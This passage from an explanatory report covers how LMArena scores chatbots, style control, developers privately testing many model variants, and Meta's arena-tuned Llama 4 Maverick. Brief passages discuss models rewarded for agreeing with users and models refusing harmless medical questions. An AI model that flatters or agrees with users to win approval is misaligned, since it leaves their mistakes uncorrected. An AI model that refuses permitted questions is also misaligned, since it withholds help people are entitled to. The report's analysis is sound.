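One likely factor is that some models spend the extra time reasoning. Scale AI compared versions of Claude with and without extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before answering, and the thinking versions did better on difficult prompts. Controlling for loading time on those prompts therefore also removes some credit for better answers. Controlling for loading time alone moved the thinking version of Claude Opus 4.1 from second place to seventh. On most prompts, extended thinking brought no consistent advantage, so the correction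 may have been fair there, but a single coefficient can't be right for both kinds of prompt.

The case for correcting for formatting is stronger, because formatting has little to do with how well a model reasons and a developer can change it with a short instruction to the model. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, didn't consistently use markdown when Scale AI called them through OpenAI's API, so users saw plainer text. When Scale AI controlled for markdown alone, o3 rose from ninth place to fifth.

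With all three controls together, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first to fourth, largely because its responses were long, and GPT-5 Chat moved up to first. How far models move depends on how each leaderboard defines style. Arena doesn't include loading time in its published account of style control, and Scale AI doesn't use Arena's proportional measure of length.

There is also some evidence that length matters less when the competing models are closely matched. Liu (2026), a blogger, analysed 98,000 battles from LMArena's 2025 data using 11 features of the text, without using the models' identities. Given a random winning answer and a random losing answer, predictions based on these features identified the winner 65.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Among models whose overall win rates were within five percentage points of each other, the figure fell to 58.5%, and the coefficient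 for word count fell from 0.58 to 0.14.

Much of the apparent value of length in the full data therefore came from uneven pairings, where the stronger model also wrote more. LMSYS's regression accounts for this by including each model's strength. But if length itself matters less when two good models meet, one coefficient fitted to all pairings will deduct too much at the top of the leaderboard, where most contests are close. Liu's method can't show whether this happens, because it doesn't estimate strength and style together. It does suggest that paragraph structure matters in close contests, and LMSYS's four style controls don't include it.

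Findeis and colleagues found that the value of length also varies with the task, and Zilinskas and colleagues found that it varies with how long the answers already are. Arena can fit separate coefficients for categories such as coding or creative writing, and it already makes an exception for search. But any single coefficient will still be too high for some requests and too low for others.

### What still wins votes

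In principle, Arena could control for many more features. Angelopoulos told Latent Space, a technology podcast and newsletter, that the company can work out which parts of style affect votes and "suck out" their influence, and that it could adjust for other measurable things, such as cost. But someone first has to think of the trait, measure it reliably in millions of answers and decide that it counts as style.

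The last step, deciding what counts as a confounder, is the hardest to justify with statistics. LMSYS says this is "to some extent up to our interpretation" and mentions words associated with refusals as a possible addition. Refusals lose heavily, so controlling for them would raise cautious models' scores. That seems fair when a model ought to refuse the request. But refusing a harmless question about medicine is a failure to help, and the correction would hide that failure.

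Warmth raises the same difficulty, since a kind tone is part of a good answer to someone who has just lost a loved one. Whoever chooses which features to control for also chooses which parts of a model's personality can raise its score. The corrected score is not a measure of a model's true quality. The uncorrected ranking may be more useful to people who want to know which model they would enjoy using, since they will get the model's style along with its substance.

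Agreement with the user is probably the most worrying trait that the default ranking doesn't adjust for. Agreeable answers did well in the 2024 votes, although Liu found no significant relationship between winning and a sycophancy score. Voters may respond to agreement on the point at issue but ignore flattering phrases, which Findeis and colleagues also found to have little effect. The case for worrying about confidence is weaker, because Fradkin and colleagues found no advantage for assertive wording once they controlled for length and accuracy.

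Suppose a developer can win one more battle per hundred by making answers either longer or more agreeable. Without style control, either change adds about 7 points to its score. With style control, longer answers add roughly nothing if the length coefficient is accurate, while more agreeable answers still add about 7. A developer that wants to climb the leaderboard will therefore work on agreeableness, and so will its competitors, because the same formula scores them all.

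Style control still helps, because length was by far the largest stylistic effect that LMSYS measured. Most of the coefficients for tone are about a tenth of its size or less. Removing the reward for length should weaken the overall pressure toward one manner of answering, and it lets developers choose shorter answers without losing as many points. But some of the remaining rewards could do more harm than the reward for length, which wastes readers' time. A reward for agreeing with users, for example, could leave their mistakes uncorrected.

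It is unclear whether developers have shifted their efforts from length and formatting to traits outside the formula, such as tone. LMArena's remark about more expressive models came eight months after LMSYS introduced style control, but the timing is weak evidence of a connection. Length and formatting still counted in full on the main ranking in April 2025, so developers had little reason to give them up for tone. A better test would measure the same traits in each developer's models before and after the default changed in mid-2025. If developers responded to the correction, answers should have stopped growing longer while traits outside the formula became more common.

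Even that test could miss an important influence, because developers can train on the votes directly without looking at the ranking. Style control changes how Arena calculates its scores but leaves the votes unchanged, so a reward model trained on the raw votes will still learn the crowd's preference for long answers unless the developer corrects for it.

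## How do developers fit their models to the arena?

Developers can test several unreleased versions of a model on the arena and launch the one voters like best. They can also train on conversations from the arena, or pay Arena to analyse how voters respond to their models. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, released in April 2025, is the clearest case of a developer using a different personality to win votes. The version that ranked second on the leaderboard was far wordier and more enthusiastic than the one the public could download. Other developers had the means and motive to do the same, but there is less evidence that they did.

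### Testing models before release

Under Arena's submission policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a developer can give Arena an unreleased model, which Arena enters in battles under a codename. OpenAI, for example, tested GPT-5 as "summit", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Once a model has a stable score and at least 1,000 votes, Arena sends the results privately to the developer and removes the model from the site. Developers can test several versions, as far as Arena's capacity allows, and withdraw any of them.

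Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) published the most detailed study of this testing, *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They combined records of about 2 million battles and audited 243 models from 42 developers. Arena's public data leaves out private models, so they also collected about 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025 and asked anonymous models who had made them. Models sometimes answer wrongly, so the counts are approximate.

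*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports 27 private model versions from Meta in the run-up to the Llama 4 launch, 10 from Google and none from academic labs. Another 16 Meta models on the separate leaderboard for image tasks brought the company's total to 43. Meta may look more unusual than it was, because the three months studied included its launch.

Google, like Meta, seems to have tested several versions of a model in parallel. One of its models took first place on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model overtook it on the 20th, and Google regained the lead the next day with a different model. Singh and colleagues think Google is unlikely to have managed this without parallel testing.

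Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI developer whose models compete on the leaderboard. They began the study after noticing that one of those models appeared in fewer battles than proprietary models did. They therefore had an interest in the outcome. However, in its published reply, LMArena disputed several of their figures but not the count of 27 Meta models.

### Why the best of many scores is too high

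Any score from a limited number of votes is partly luck. Suppose a developer tests N equally good versions of a model. Each has the same true score R, and each measured score equals R plus a random error with standard deviation s. If the developer keeps only the highest score, that score will on average be:

E[best score] = R + s × m(N)

Here m(N) is the average value of the largest of N random draws from a standard bell curve. It is 0 for one draw, 0.56 for two, 1.54 for ten and 2.00 for 27. Each score is unbiased by itself, but picking the highest favors versions whose scores were raised by random error.

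The size of s depends on the number of votes, n. A win rate near 50% has a standard error of 0.5/√n, and one percentage point of win rate is worth about 7 Arena points, so s is about 347/√n. The best score is then too high by the following amounts:

| Identical versions tested | With 1,000 votes each | With 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points |
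| 27 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points |

A gain of 22 points is nearly the whole gap between first and tenth place in late November 2026.

Singh and colleagues simulated larger gains, but their figures are inconsistent. One passage gives about 100 points from 10 versions, and another gives about 50 points from 20. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that these numbers depend on how much variation the researchers assumed. It put the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The formula above gives 14, so LMArena's estimate is more realistic if luck is the only difference between versions.

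Singh and colleagues also tried the method on the real leaderboard. They submitted two copies of Aya Vision 8B, a small Cohere model, without telling LMArena that they were identical. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four other models scored between them. LMArena replied that the margins of error, about 20 points either way, overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer can still benefit from the noise if it can discard the lower score.

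The researchers then submitted two different versions of a larger model, Aya Vision 32B, both of which had done well in Cohere's internal tests. In the arena, they scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. That gap is a little more than twice its standard error, so voters probably did prefer one version.

Real differences like this matter more for personality than luck does, because new votes won't remove them. Suppose 27 versions differ in their true scores by a standard deviation of 20 points, and each gets 1,000 votes. On average, the top scorer will measure about 46 points above the typical version. About 35 of those points reflect a real difference, and the other 11 are luck that disappears as new votes come in.

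LMArena regards such gains as model improvements and says that helping developers find their best models is good. That is reasonable when the winning version gives more accurate answers. If the versions differ mainly in tone and length, though, the developer has chosen a personality. No one can tell from the scores alone which of these happened. A developer that always picked its releases this way could move its models steadily toward voters' tastes without training on any votes.

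### Entering near-copies in public

A developer can also benefit from luck without hiding any scores. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when developers put several identical or nearly identical models on the public leaderboard, in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*. Each copy collects its own votes, so each one gives the developer another chance to rank first by luck.

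Submitting extra copies of a model can provably raise its ranking, even when all voters share the same preferences and the Bradley–Terry model describes them perfectly. An extra copy also gives every other model a new opponent, which can help or hurt the developer, but this effect shrinks as each pair of models collects more votes. Copying helps when a model has a realistic but uncertain chance of coming first, overall or in a category such as low-cost models. In simulations based on Arena data, some models rose substantially with only one or a few copies. Scores are close enough for luck to affect the rankings, since the first-ranked model at the time beat the twentieth in only 58% of their battles.

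Hays and colleagues propose a remedy called You-Rank-We-Rank. Each developer ranks its own models, and whenever the votes contradict that ranking, all the models involved receive the lowest of their scores. Suppose a developer submits model A and an identical copy, B, and ranks A first. If A scores 1500 and B scores 1512, both get 1500. If B scores 1490, A keeps its 1500. A lucky score for B therefore can't raise A's score. Arena's published policy has no such rule.

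Identical copies make the ranking less accurate, which is a problem for people who rely on the leaderboard. They matter much less for the variety of personalities, because a developer can gain places this way without changing how its model behaves.

### Training on arena data

Developers also receive data from the arena that they can use for training. According to Singh and colleagues, a developer that runs its model on its own servers can see every prompt the arena sends it. If another company hosts the model, the developer can often get only public data, or request 20% of the data from its model's battles. Arena also shares conversations with developers that test unreleased models, to help them improve those models.

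Developers that test more versions collect more data. When Cohere went from testing one private version to three, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all arena data and Google 19.2%. By comparison, 83 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, received 29.7% between them.

LMArena objected that the study put the share of open models at only 8.8% when the true share was 40.9%. Most of this disagreement is about labels, because Singh and colleagues counted fully open-source models (8.9%) separately from other open models, and the two categories add up to 38.6%. LMArena also said that it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience, and that the biggest labs often have several of them.

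Past prompts are useful partly because users repeat them. Of the prompts that Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% came up again word for word in January.

Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model to estimate how much training on arena data might help. They trained each version for the same number of steps, with arena data making up 0%, 30% or 70% of the examples. The rest came from Cohere's own collection, which covers instruction following, mathematics, code and several languages. They then compared each version with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from arena users, using GPT-4o as the judge. They also gave each version MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

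| Arena data in the training mix | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate on ArenaHard more than doubled, while MMLU scores fell slightly. The model evidently learned something from the arena data that helps with arena prompts but not with a general knowledge test.

LMArena objected that ArenaHard uses a fixed set of prompts and an AI judge, so a higher ArenaHard score doesn't show that a model would win more human votes. Singh and colleagues point out that ArenaHard's rankings correlate 98.6% with the arena's. But that correlation comes from models developed in the usual way, and it could weaken for a model trained specifically on arena data. AI judges also weigh length and bold text differently from human voters.

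The experiment doesn't show whether the model's personality changed. The model may have learned to write longer, better-organised answers, or to handle the kinds of puzzle that arena users like to set. MMLU can't separate these explanations, because it measures only whether the model picks the right option. The researchers also didn't test conversational data from another source, which might have helped as much.

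Developers can also pay LMArena to evaluate their models. The service includes samples of users' feedback, so before a launch a developer can learn which version users prefer and study the answers that lost.

Some developers may commission training data that imitates the arena. According to AI CERTs, Business Insider reported in July 2025 on contractor projects meant to raise the rank of xAI's Grok 3 on the web development leaderboard. Contractors on a Scale AI platform allegedly supplied prompts that resembled the leaderboard's tasks. LMArena's chief executive called such data collection a normal part of developing models. A developer could use the same approach for ordinary chat, though the report concerns coding and isn't evidence that xAI changed Grok's manner.

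### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025. In its announcement, quoted at the time by the programmer and blogger Willison, Meta advertised an LMArena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version". The score put that version in second place, but people who downloaded Maverick got a different model.

Testers soon noticed that Maverick performed differently outside the arena, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). In response, LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles and added the public version to the leaderboard, where it ranked 32nd by 12 April.

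The published battles let Findeis and colleagues compare the two personalities. They gave the public version the same prompts and scored the paired answers with their strength measure. Positive numbers here mean that the arena version showed more of the trait, and 1 is the maximum:

| Trait | Arena version compared with public version |
|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.97 |
| More bold and italic text | 0.96 |
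| More enthusiastic tone | 0.95 |
| Engages more actively with the user | 0.95 |
| More personal pronouns | 0.94 |
| Follows the requested format more strictly | −0.14 |
| More formal language | −0.37 |
| More concise | −0.75 |

These differences are extreme. A strength of 0.97 means that the arena version gave the more verbose answer in at least 97 of every 100 pairs. It was also less likely to follow the format a user had asked for, apparently as a side effect of its style.

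Switching on style control moved the arena version from second place to fifth, with a score of 1307. If length and layout explained the whole gap between the two versions, correcting for them should have moved it much closer to 32nd. Some of the remaining advantage may have come from its enthusiasm and way of engaging with users, which the correction didn't cover. The two versions may also have differed in ability, and one average coefficient may correct too little for an unusually wordy model. The comparison therefore shows that the two personalities differed, but not how many places each trait was worth.

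LMArena said in a statement, which Willison reproduced, that Meta had not read the rules as LMArena expected and should have made clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Meta spokesperson Ashley Gabriel answered that "we experiment with all types of custom variants" and described the model as a version optimised for chat that also did well on LMArena, according to The Verge Today's *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming*. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied that the company had trained on test sets and blamed uneven quality on services that were still adjusting their Llama 4 software.

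Al-Dahle's explanation may account for some of the early complaints, but it can't explain why the two models' styles differ so much. His denial also doesn't address tuning a model to please voters, which a developer can do without seeing any test questions in advance.

Meta didn't clearly break a rule. As heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes, LMArena had not specifically forbidden customised versions, and Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. But Meta didn't tell readers that the score belonged to a model they couldn't download.

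Singh and colleagues couldn't see the scores of Meta's 27 private versions, so they can't show that Meta chose the experimental Maverick because it scored highest. But Meta said it had a chat-optimised version, and it advertised that version's score while releasing a different one. This is good evidence that a developer can gain many places on the leaderboard by adjusting a model's personality to suit voters.

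### What Arena changed

LMArena promised to update its policies after the Maverick episode, and again a few weeks later in its response to *The Leaderboard Illusion*. In that response, it denied secretly favouring large companies. It said that it had published its rules for testing unreleased models in March 2024, and that any developer could submit as many versions as capacity allowed. It also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025.

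The arena's first defence was that it publishes a score only for the model a developer releases. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, replied that this policy lets a developer test dozens of versions, release the winner and keep the other scores private. He asked for a note beside each top model stating how many versions its developer had tested and how they scored.

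LMArena then offered to mark a score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in after release, if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. Arena's current policy treats the score of any model tested before release as preliminary until the model has "enough fresh votes", however many versions the developer tried.

New votes reduce the luck in a winning score, though they may not remove it. If Arena adds 2,000 new votes to 1,000 old ones, the 22 points gained by luck from testing 27 identical versions shrink to about 7, which is still as large as the gap between first and second place in late November 2026. If Arena discards the old votes, that luck disappears.

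The policy also addresses the Maverick problem. A developer can get a score shortly before a model's general release only if it confirms in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until Arena can retest it.

Developers can change a model's manner without changing the model itself. The 30 April 2026 version of Arena's policy allowed them to choose a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users normally don't see. A developer could use one to ask for longer or friendlier answers only on the arena. This option does not appear in the current policy.

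Arena hasn't adopted the two reforms that would do most to limit selection. Singh and colleagues wanted it to publish the score of every version a developer tests and to set a fixed limit on private versions, such as three at a time. Without these rules, developers can still compare many personalities in private and release the most popular.

Requiring developers to release the same model they test makes the ranking less misleading, but it may also increase the pressure to release models with the personality voters prefer. In 2025, Meta could show voters a model with a different manner from the one people could download, which the current rule doesn't allow.

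### How many developers do this?

Few developers have said publicly how much they train for arena votes. Meta came closest when it described its custom versions. Elon Musk has shown that he follows the ranking by calling Grok 4.1's score of 1481 "not bad for now", according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Grok's 1481 ELO 'Not Bad For Now'*. But his interest in the score doesn't show how the company achieved it, since a developer could raise a score by making its model more accurate.

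It is hard to find developers who have publicly refused to optimise for the arena. This is weak evidence that they all do it, because a developer that ignores the ranking has no particular reason to announce it. LMArena says that developers make different choices about how to use and value human preferences, and that some engage with its community more than others. The Decoder thought other companies probably tune their models much as Meta did, but gave no examples.

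Testing a model on the arena doesn't always seem to push it toward the style that voters reward. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on the arena before release. Findeis and colleagues later gave GPT-5 and its predecessor GPT-4o the same 500 prompts from arena users, and GPT-5 used far less bold and italic text (−0.65) and was somewhat less verbose (−0.21). OpenAI may have accepted losing some votes in exchange for plainer answers, or it may have expected better answers to make up for the lost votes.

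## Should competition on one leaderboard make developers alike?

Competition on one leaderboard can make developers' models more alike or keep them different, depending largely on whether all developers find the same improvements easy. If they do, they all gain most from the same changes. But if one is better at coding and another at creative writing, each may do better by building on its strength. Arena's scores since 2024 fit a mixture of the two, as models have drawn closer in performance but some developers have kept distinct strengths. Any developer can easily change a model's style, so competition probably tends to make personalities more alike.

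### A contest over capabilities

In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) treat a leaderboard as a contest in which each developer divides its effort among several capabilities, such as coding and mathematics. Effort costs money, and developers differ in how well they turn it into results. Each developer *i* therefore has its own production function, Fᵢ, which gives the capability levels θᵢ = Fᵢ(xᵢ) that it reaches by spending effort xᵢ.

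Each developer wants a high win rate but has to pay for the effort, so its payoff is:

uᵢ = [1/(N − 1)] Σⱼ Σₖ wₖ σ(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ) − c(total effort)

N is the number of developers, *j* indexes the rivals, and *k* indexes the capabilities. The weight wₖ measures how much capability *k* counts toward the overall win rate, σ converts a lead over a rival into a probability of winning, and c is the cost of effort. If σ is the logistic curve that Arena uses, each capability has its own Bradley–Terry contest.

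The analysis looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no developer can gain by changing only its own effort. It then measures the similarity of two developers' capability profiles, θᵢ and θⱼ, by the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 when both have the same relative strengths, even if one is much better overall, and 0 when they have no strengths in common.

Similar production functions lead to similar profiles. If two developers' functions are identical, there is an equilibrium in which their profiles are identical too. If the functions differ by at most a small amount ε, both in what they produce and in the return on extra effort, then:

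similarity ≥ 1 − Cε²

C is a constant that depends on how stable the equilibrium is and how capable the two developers are. Because ε is squared, small differences between developers have very little effect on their profiles. The result holds only if the equilibrium is stable, meaning that a slight change in one developer's abilities doesn't disrupt everyone's plans.

Comparative advantage works the other way. A developer has a comparative advantage in coding if further progress there costs it little relative to progress elsewhere, compared with its rivals. Suppose the costs of further progress differ between two developers by at least δ, whatever level they have reached. Raman and colleagues prove that their capabilities must then differ by at least:

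δ / [L(1 + ρ)]

L measures how sharply a developer's incentives change with its capabilities, and ρ gets smaller as the number of rivals grows. This distance includes differences in overall strength, so it guarantees different profiles only when it is larger than those differences could explain.

### Two developers, worked through

The paper gives an example with two developers and two capabilities, here called coding and writing. Each capability counts for half the win rate. A developer's level in a capability is its productivity there times log(1 + effort), so each extra unit of effort adds less than the one before. Developer A has a productivity of 1 in coding and 1/4 in writing, and B has the reverse. A total effort of *s* costs *s*/18.

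In equilibrium, A spends one unit on coding and nothing on writing, while B does the opposite. To see why A is content with this, compare what a little more effort would bring in each capability. A's coding level is log 2 and B's is 0, so A wins two-thirds of the coding battles. At that point the win curve has a slope of 2/9. The gain from a little more coding effort is the weight times the slope times the return on effort:

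½ × 2/9 × ½ = 1/18

That equals the cost, so A has no reason to do more or less. A's first bit of effort on writing would bring ½ × 2/9 × ¼ = 1/36, which is half its cost. So A leaves writing to B, and their profiles have a similarity of 0.

Now set all four productivities to 1. The two developers face the same problem in both capabilities, and if they spend the same effort *x* on each, they are level. The win curve is steepest there, with a slope of 1/4, so effort stops paying when:

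½ × ¼ × 1/(1 + x) = 1/18

This gives x = 1.25, so both developers choose (1.25, 1.25) and their profiles are identical. Each still wins half of its battles overall, as it did when they specialised, but now uses 2.5 units of effort instead of 1.

Solving the same conditions for values in between shows how quickly the profiles become alike:

| Productivity in the weaker capability | Effort on the stronger one | Effort on the weaker one | Similarity of profiles |
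|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 3/4 | 1.16 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| 9/10 | 1.23 | 1.01 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1 |

A developer specialises completely only if it is at most half as productive in its weaker capability. With a 10% disadvantage, the developers' profiles remain almost the same.

Developers also specialise less when the penalty for effort is smaller. With productivities of 1 and 1/4 again, each developer starts to work on its weaker capability once the penalty falls below 1/50 per unit of effort. At that point, returns on its stronger capability have diminished so much that effort on the weaker one wins more comparisons. However small the penalty gets, the similarity between the profiles stays below about 0.47. They become identical in this example only if the two productivities are equal.

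Developers can also end up alike when their methods are very different. In another example from the paper, one developer puts all its effort into one kind of investment and its rival puts everything into the other. Both become strong in the capability that wins most battles, which carries 65% of the weight, and the similarity of their profiles is 0.99999. Evidence that developers train their models differently therefore doesn't show that the models will differ.

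### What happened on Arena

Raman and colleagues compared these ideas with Arena's records from March 2024 to September 2026, which cover 422 models from 59 organisations. They used eight categories that were available throughout, including coding, mathematics, creative writing and instruction following. They followed each developer's highest-rated model.

Performance converged. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leader and the tenth-ranked model fell by 53%, averaged across categories. The gap to the 20th fell by 61% and the gap to the 50th by 66%. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader rose 2.4-fold, so the crowding wasn't only due to a few companies releasing many models. Some of it may still be due to the number of models listed, because a longer list is more likely to have ten models near the top. The trend may not last, since the gap between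 first and tenth on the overall text leaderboard widened again in the autumn of 2026.

When any of 12 developers replaced its top model, it tended to improve most in the categories where it had been furthest behind its best rival. For every additional 10 points it had been behind in a category, it gained 4.8 more points there on average. This estimate adjusts for each developer's usual standing in each category, so it can be high even if developers have lasting strengths and weaknesses.

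Noise can create a false slope of this kind. If bad luck lowers a model's score, the model seems further behind than it is, and its successor seems to improve more. To check for this, the researchers randomly split 116,257 battles into two halves and measured the apparent "catch-up" between them, where no model had changed. The slope was about 0.10, far too small to explain 0.48. Correcting for this noise made almost no difference to their main estimate.

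The evidence on capability profiles is harder to read. Raman and colleagues wanted to remove differences in overall strength and in the general level of each category, so they fitted:

score = overall average + developer effect + category effect + remainder

The remainders show where a developer does better or worse than its overall strength would suggest. Their average similarity between developers was −0.048. Shuffling the remainders among developers at random gave −0.051, so the profiles were practically no more alike than chance would produce. Values slightly below zero are expected because the remainders in each category must balance out across developers.

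But this test can't detect a profile that all developers share. Suppose three developers score 1500, 1450 and 1400 in coding and each scores exactly 20 points less in writing. Their relative strengths are identical, but the developer and category effects fully account for every score, so the remainders are all zero. With real votes, the remainders would be only noise, which would be no more alike across developers than expected by chance.

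Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, found the same problem when they studied how often language models agree on multiple-choice questions. Most of the apparent excess agreement disappeared once their baseline allowed for some questions being harder than others. But when they fitted that baseline to OpenAI's models alone, even those models seemed unrelated, because the baseline attributed their shared mistakes to difficult questions. The similarity reappeared as they added other developers' models. A finding that models are no more alike than chance therefore depends on which similarities the baseline already accounts for.

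Lasting differences between developers are better evidence against complete sameness. In 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category, the remainder had the same sign in every quarter. Cohere, for example, was always relatively strong in creative writing, and Anthropic was always relatively weak in the English category. If the signs were random, such runs would almost never last more than two years, but the quarters aren't fully independent because a developer may keep the same top model for several of them.

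Some developers also resembled one another. Google and Meta were relatively strong in creative writing and long conversations but relatively weak in coding and mathematics. OpenAI and Anthropic were both strong in instruction following and long requests. These similarities suggest that some competitors can become alike while the field as a whole stays varied.

The size of the remainders is the most direct evidence on convergence, because it should shrink if all developers move toward one profile. It grew at first and then declined, both for the 14 developers present throughout and for the full set. Developers still have different strengths, but the differences have recently become smaller.

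### Who uses the crowded field, and what caused it?

People have also spread their use over more models. OpenRouter is a service that passes requests from users and apps to many developers' models, and Raman and colleagues analysed its traffic from January 2025. Models within 150 points of Arena's leader handled 70% of the tokens. To measure how widely use was spread, the researchers calculated an effective number of models:

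effective number = 1 / (sum of squared market shares)

Four models with equal shares have an effective number of 4. If one of the four has 85% and the others have 5% each, the effective number is about 1.4. Between January 2025 and August 2026, the effective number of models rose 2.4-fold and the effective number of developers rose 2.7-fold.

People choosing different models for their different strengths would produce this pattern, but so would people choosing between interchangeable models by price or availability. OpenRouter also covers only part of the market, and some of its traffic comes from software that selects a model automatically. The usage data therefore show that more competitors have found users, but are weak evidence of how different their models are.

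Raman and colleagues warn that none of their results shows that leaderboards caused these changes, since competition and model development evolve together. One of their checks supports this caution. When they separated a developer's weakness in a category from the strength of its best rival, they found no evidence that a stronger rival led to a better new model. The catch-up had more to do with the developer's own weakness. Developers may have been responding to customer complaints or making the easiest improvements, and might have done so without a public ranking.

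### Paying for wins or for value

Win rate can reward sameness because it counts how often people choose a model, but not how much they gain from the choice. Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *Impacts of Aggregation on Model Diversity and Consumer Utility*, study this with a set of tasks on which each model provides some value, *v*. Users tend to pick the better model but make mistakes, and they pick model *m* with probability:

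pₘ = exp(vₘ/β) / Σ exp(v/β)

The sum covers all the models on offer, and a larger β means more mistakes.

Two developers chasing win rate will want to improve on the same task if neither finds improvements easier to make than the other does. Because one developer's win is the other's loss, a small improvement raises either one's win rate by p(1 − p)/β. Suppose A wins 95% of battles against B in coding and 60% in writing. For both developers, p(1 − p) is about 0.05 in coding and 0.24 in writing. Both therefore turn to writing, where more battles are close enough for a small improvement to change the result. In the contest that Raman and colleagues describe, developers can specialise because one may find a given improvement easier to make than the other does.

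A strong newcomer has a similar reason to copy existing models. Donahue and Raghavan prove that a new model with enough total value to distribute gets the most wins by equalising its win rate across tasks. If its only rival has 6 in coding and 4 in writing, and the newcomer has 12 to distribute, the newcomer's best split with β = 1 is 7 and 5, which is the rival's profile raised by one point on each task.

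They propose a different measure, weighted win rate, which multiplies the chance that users pick a model by the value they get from it:

weighted win rate = pₘ × vₘ

The difference shows in their example of a newcomer facing one rival that offers 5 on each of two tasks, again with β = 1. The last column adds the weighted win rate:

| Newcomer's value on the two tasks | Average win rate | Average weighted win rate |
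|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 27% | 1.1 |
| 8 and 0 | 48% | 3.8 |
| 6 and 6 | 73% | 4.4 |
| 12 and 0 | 50% | 6.0 |

A weak newcomer with 8 units of value to distribute specialises under either measure, because it can't compete everywhere. A stronger one with 12 units spreads them evenly if the goal is wins, but still specialises if the goal is a high weighted win rate. Users get an average value of about 8.5 when the newcomer specialises, compared with 5.7 when it doesn't, because they can usually go to the rival for the other task.

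These results assume that a developer can trade a score of 6 on each of two tasks for a 12 on one of them, but in practice most capabilities have limits. Donahue and Raghavan tested their theory on MT-Bench-101, a benchmark with 13 tasks and a maximum score of 10 on each. They gave a hypothetical newcomer 120 points to distribute. The best plan for win rate gave each task between about 6 and 10 points. The best plan for weighted win rate gave full marks to 12 tasks and zero to the other, which is much weaker specialisation than the theory first suggests.

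For developers that already have models on the market, weighted win rate guarantees different priorities only if the models already differ enough. It can make users worse off, though it never did among the pairs of real models tested. Measuring value is a larger obstacle. Arena would have to ask users how good an answer was as well as which one was better, and people often score answers inconsistently. The "both are bad" button already collects a little of this information. Ratings could also reward flattery if people give higher scores to answers that please them.

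### When it pays to be different

An earlier paper, *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (Raghavan, 2024), is more hopeful about competition. It studies people who use AI to produce content and get less for it when others produce the same thing. Suppose one kind of story is worth 3, another is worth 2, and two writers who choose the same kind split its value. A writer alone would always choose the first. With a competitor, each writer's best strategy is to choose the first kind 80% of the time and the second 20%. More competitors make the mix more varied, but still less varied than would be best for everyone.

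Raghavan found the same pattern when language models played Scattergories, a word game that rewards answers nobody else gives. Alone, Llama 3.1 gave a valid answer 92% of the time and Phi-3.5 only 68%. But Phi-3.5's valid answers were more varied, and with enough players it did better than Llama. Raghavan suggests that developers might likewise fill gaps in the market, for example with a style that most users don't want but no existing tool offers.

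An arena gives developers much less reason to make their models distinctive, because similar models don't split the vote. Imagine that 60% of voters like a chatty style and 40% like a dry one, and that two chatty models compete with one dry model. In separate battles, each chatty model beats the dry one 60% of the time and wins half its battles against the other chatty one, for an average of 55%. The dry model wins 40% and comes last. If voters instead saw all three answers and picked one, the chatty models would get 30% each and the dry one would come first with 40%. Raghavan suggests that letting Chatbot Arena voters choose among several answers might favour distinctive models.

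Competition for customers is closer to the three-way choice, because a person choosing a chatbot can consider the whole market. Developers may therefore have a commercial reason to differ even while the leaderboard rewards similarity.

### A race that doesn't settle

The contests so far reward developers for each extra win. In practice, much of the benefit may come from rank, as when a company announces that its model is first. Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, study developers who can raise a model's score through post-training aimed at one particular test. A developer has a reason to do this whenever overtaking the next model costs less than the higher rank is worth:

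cost of overtaking < reward for the higher rank − reward for the present rank

If this holds anywhere on the leaderboard when nobody is doing such training, there is provably no stable outcome. Whenever one developer overtakes another, the one overtaken has a reason to respond, so the race continues. The analysis covers tests with fixed scores, but the condition is easy to meet on Arena, where scores are so close that one more win in a hundred can move a model up several places.

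Chen and colleagues propose giving all models the same training for a test before comparing them. They estimated the effect with five sizes of Qwen2.5, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on a test of common-sense reasoning. Without shared preparation, 18 extra training steps were enough for one model to overtake another. After 3,000 steps of shared preparation, overtaking would have taken at least 384,668 extra steps. It was no longer worth trying because the shared preparation had already used up the easy gains.

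This remedy wouldn't suit personality, because training every model on the same arena votes before a battle might well end the competition over style, but only by giving all of them the style that voters prefer. The work by Chen and colleagues is about effort and rank and doesn't predict whether competitors become alike, but it suggests that developers may keep adjusting their models for votes long after this has stopped giving anyone a lasting lead.

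### From capability to personality

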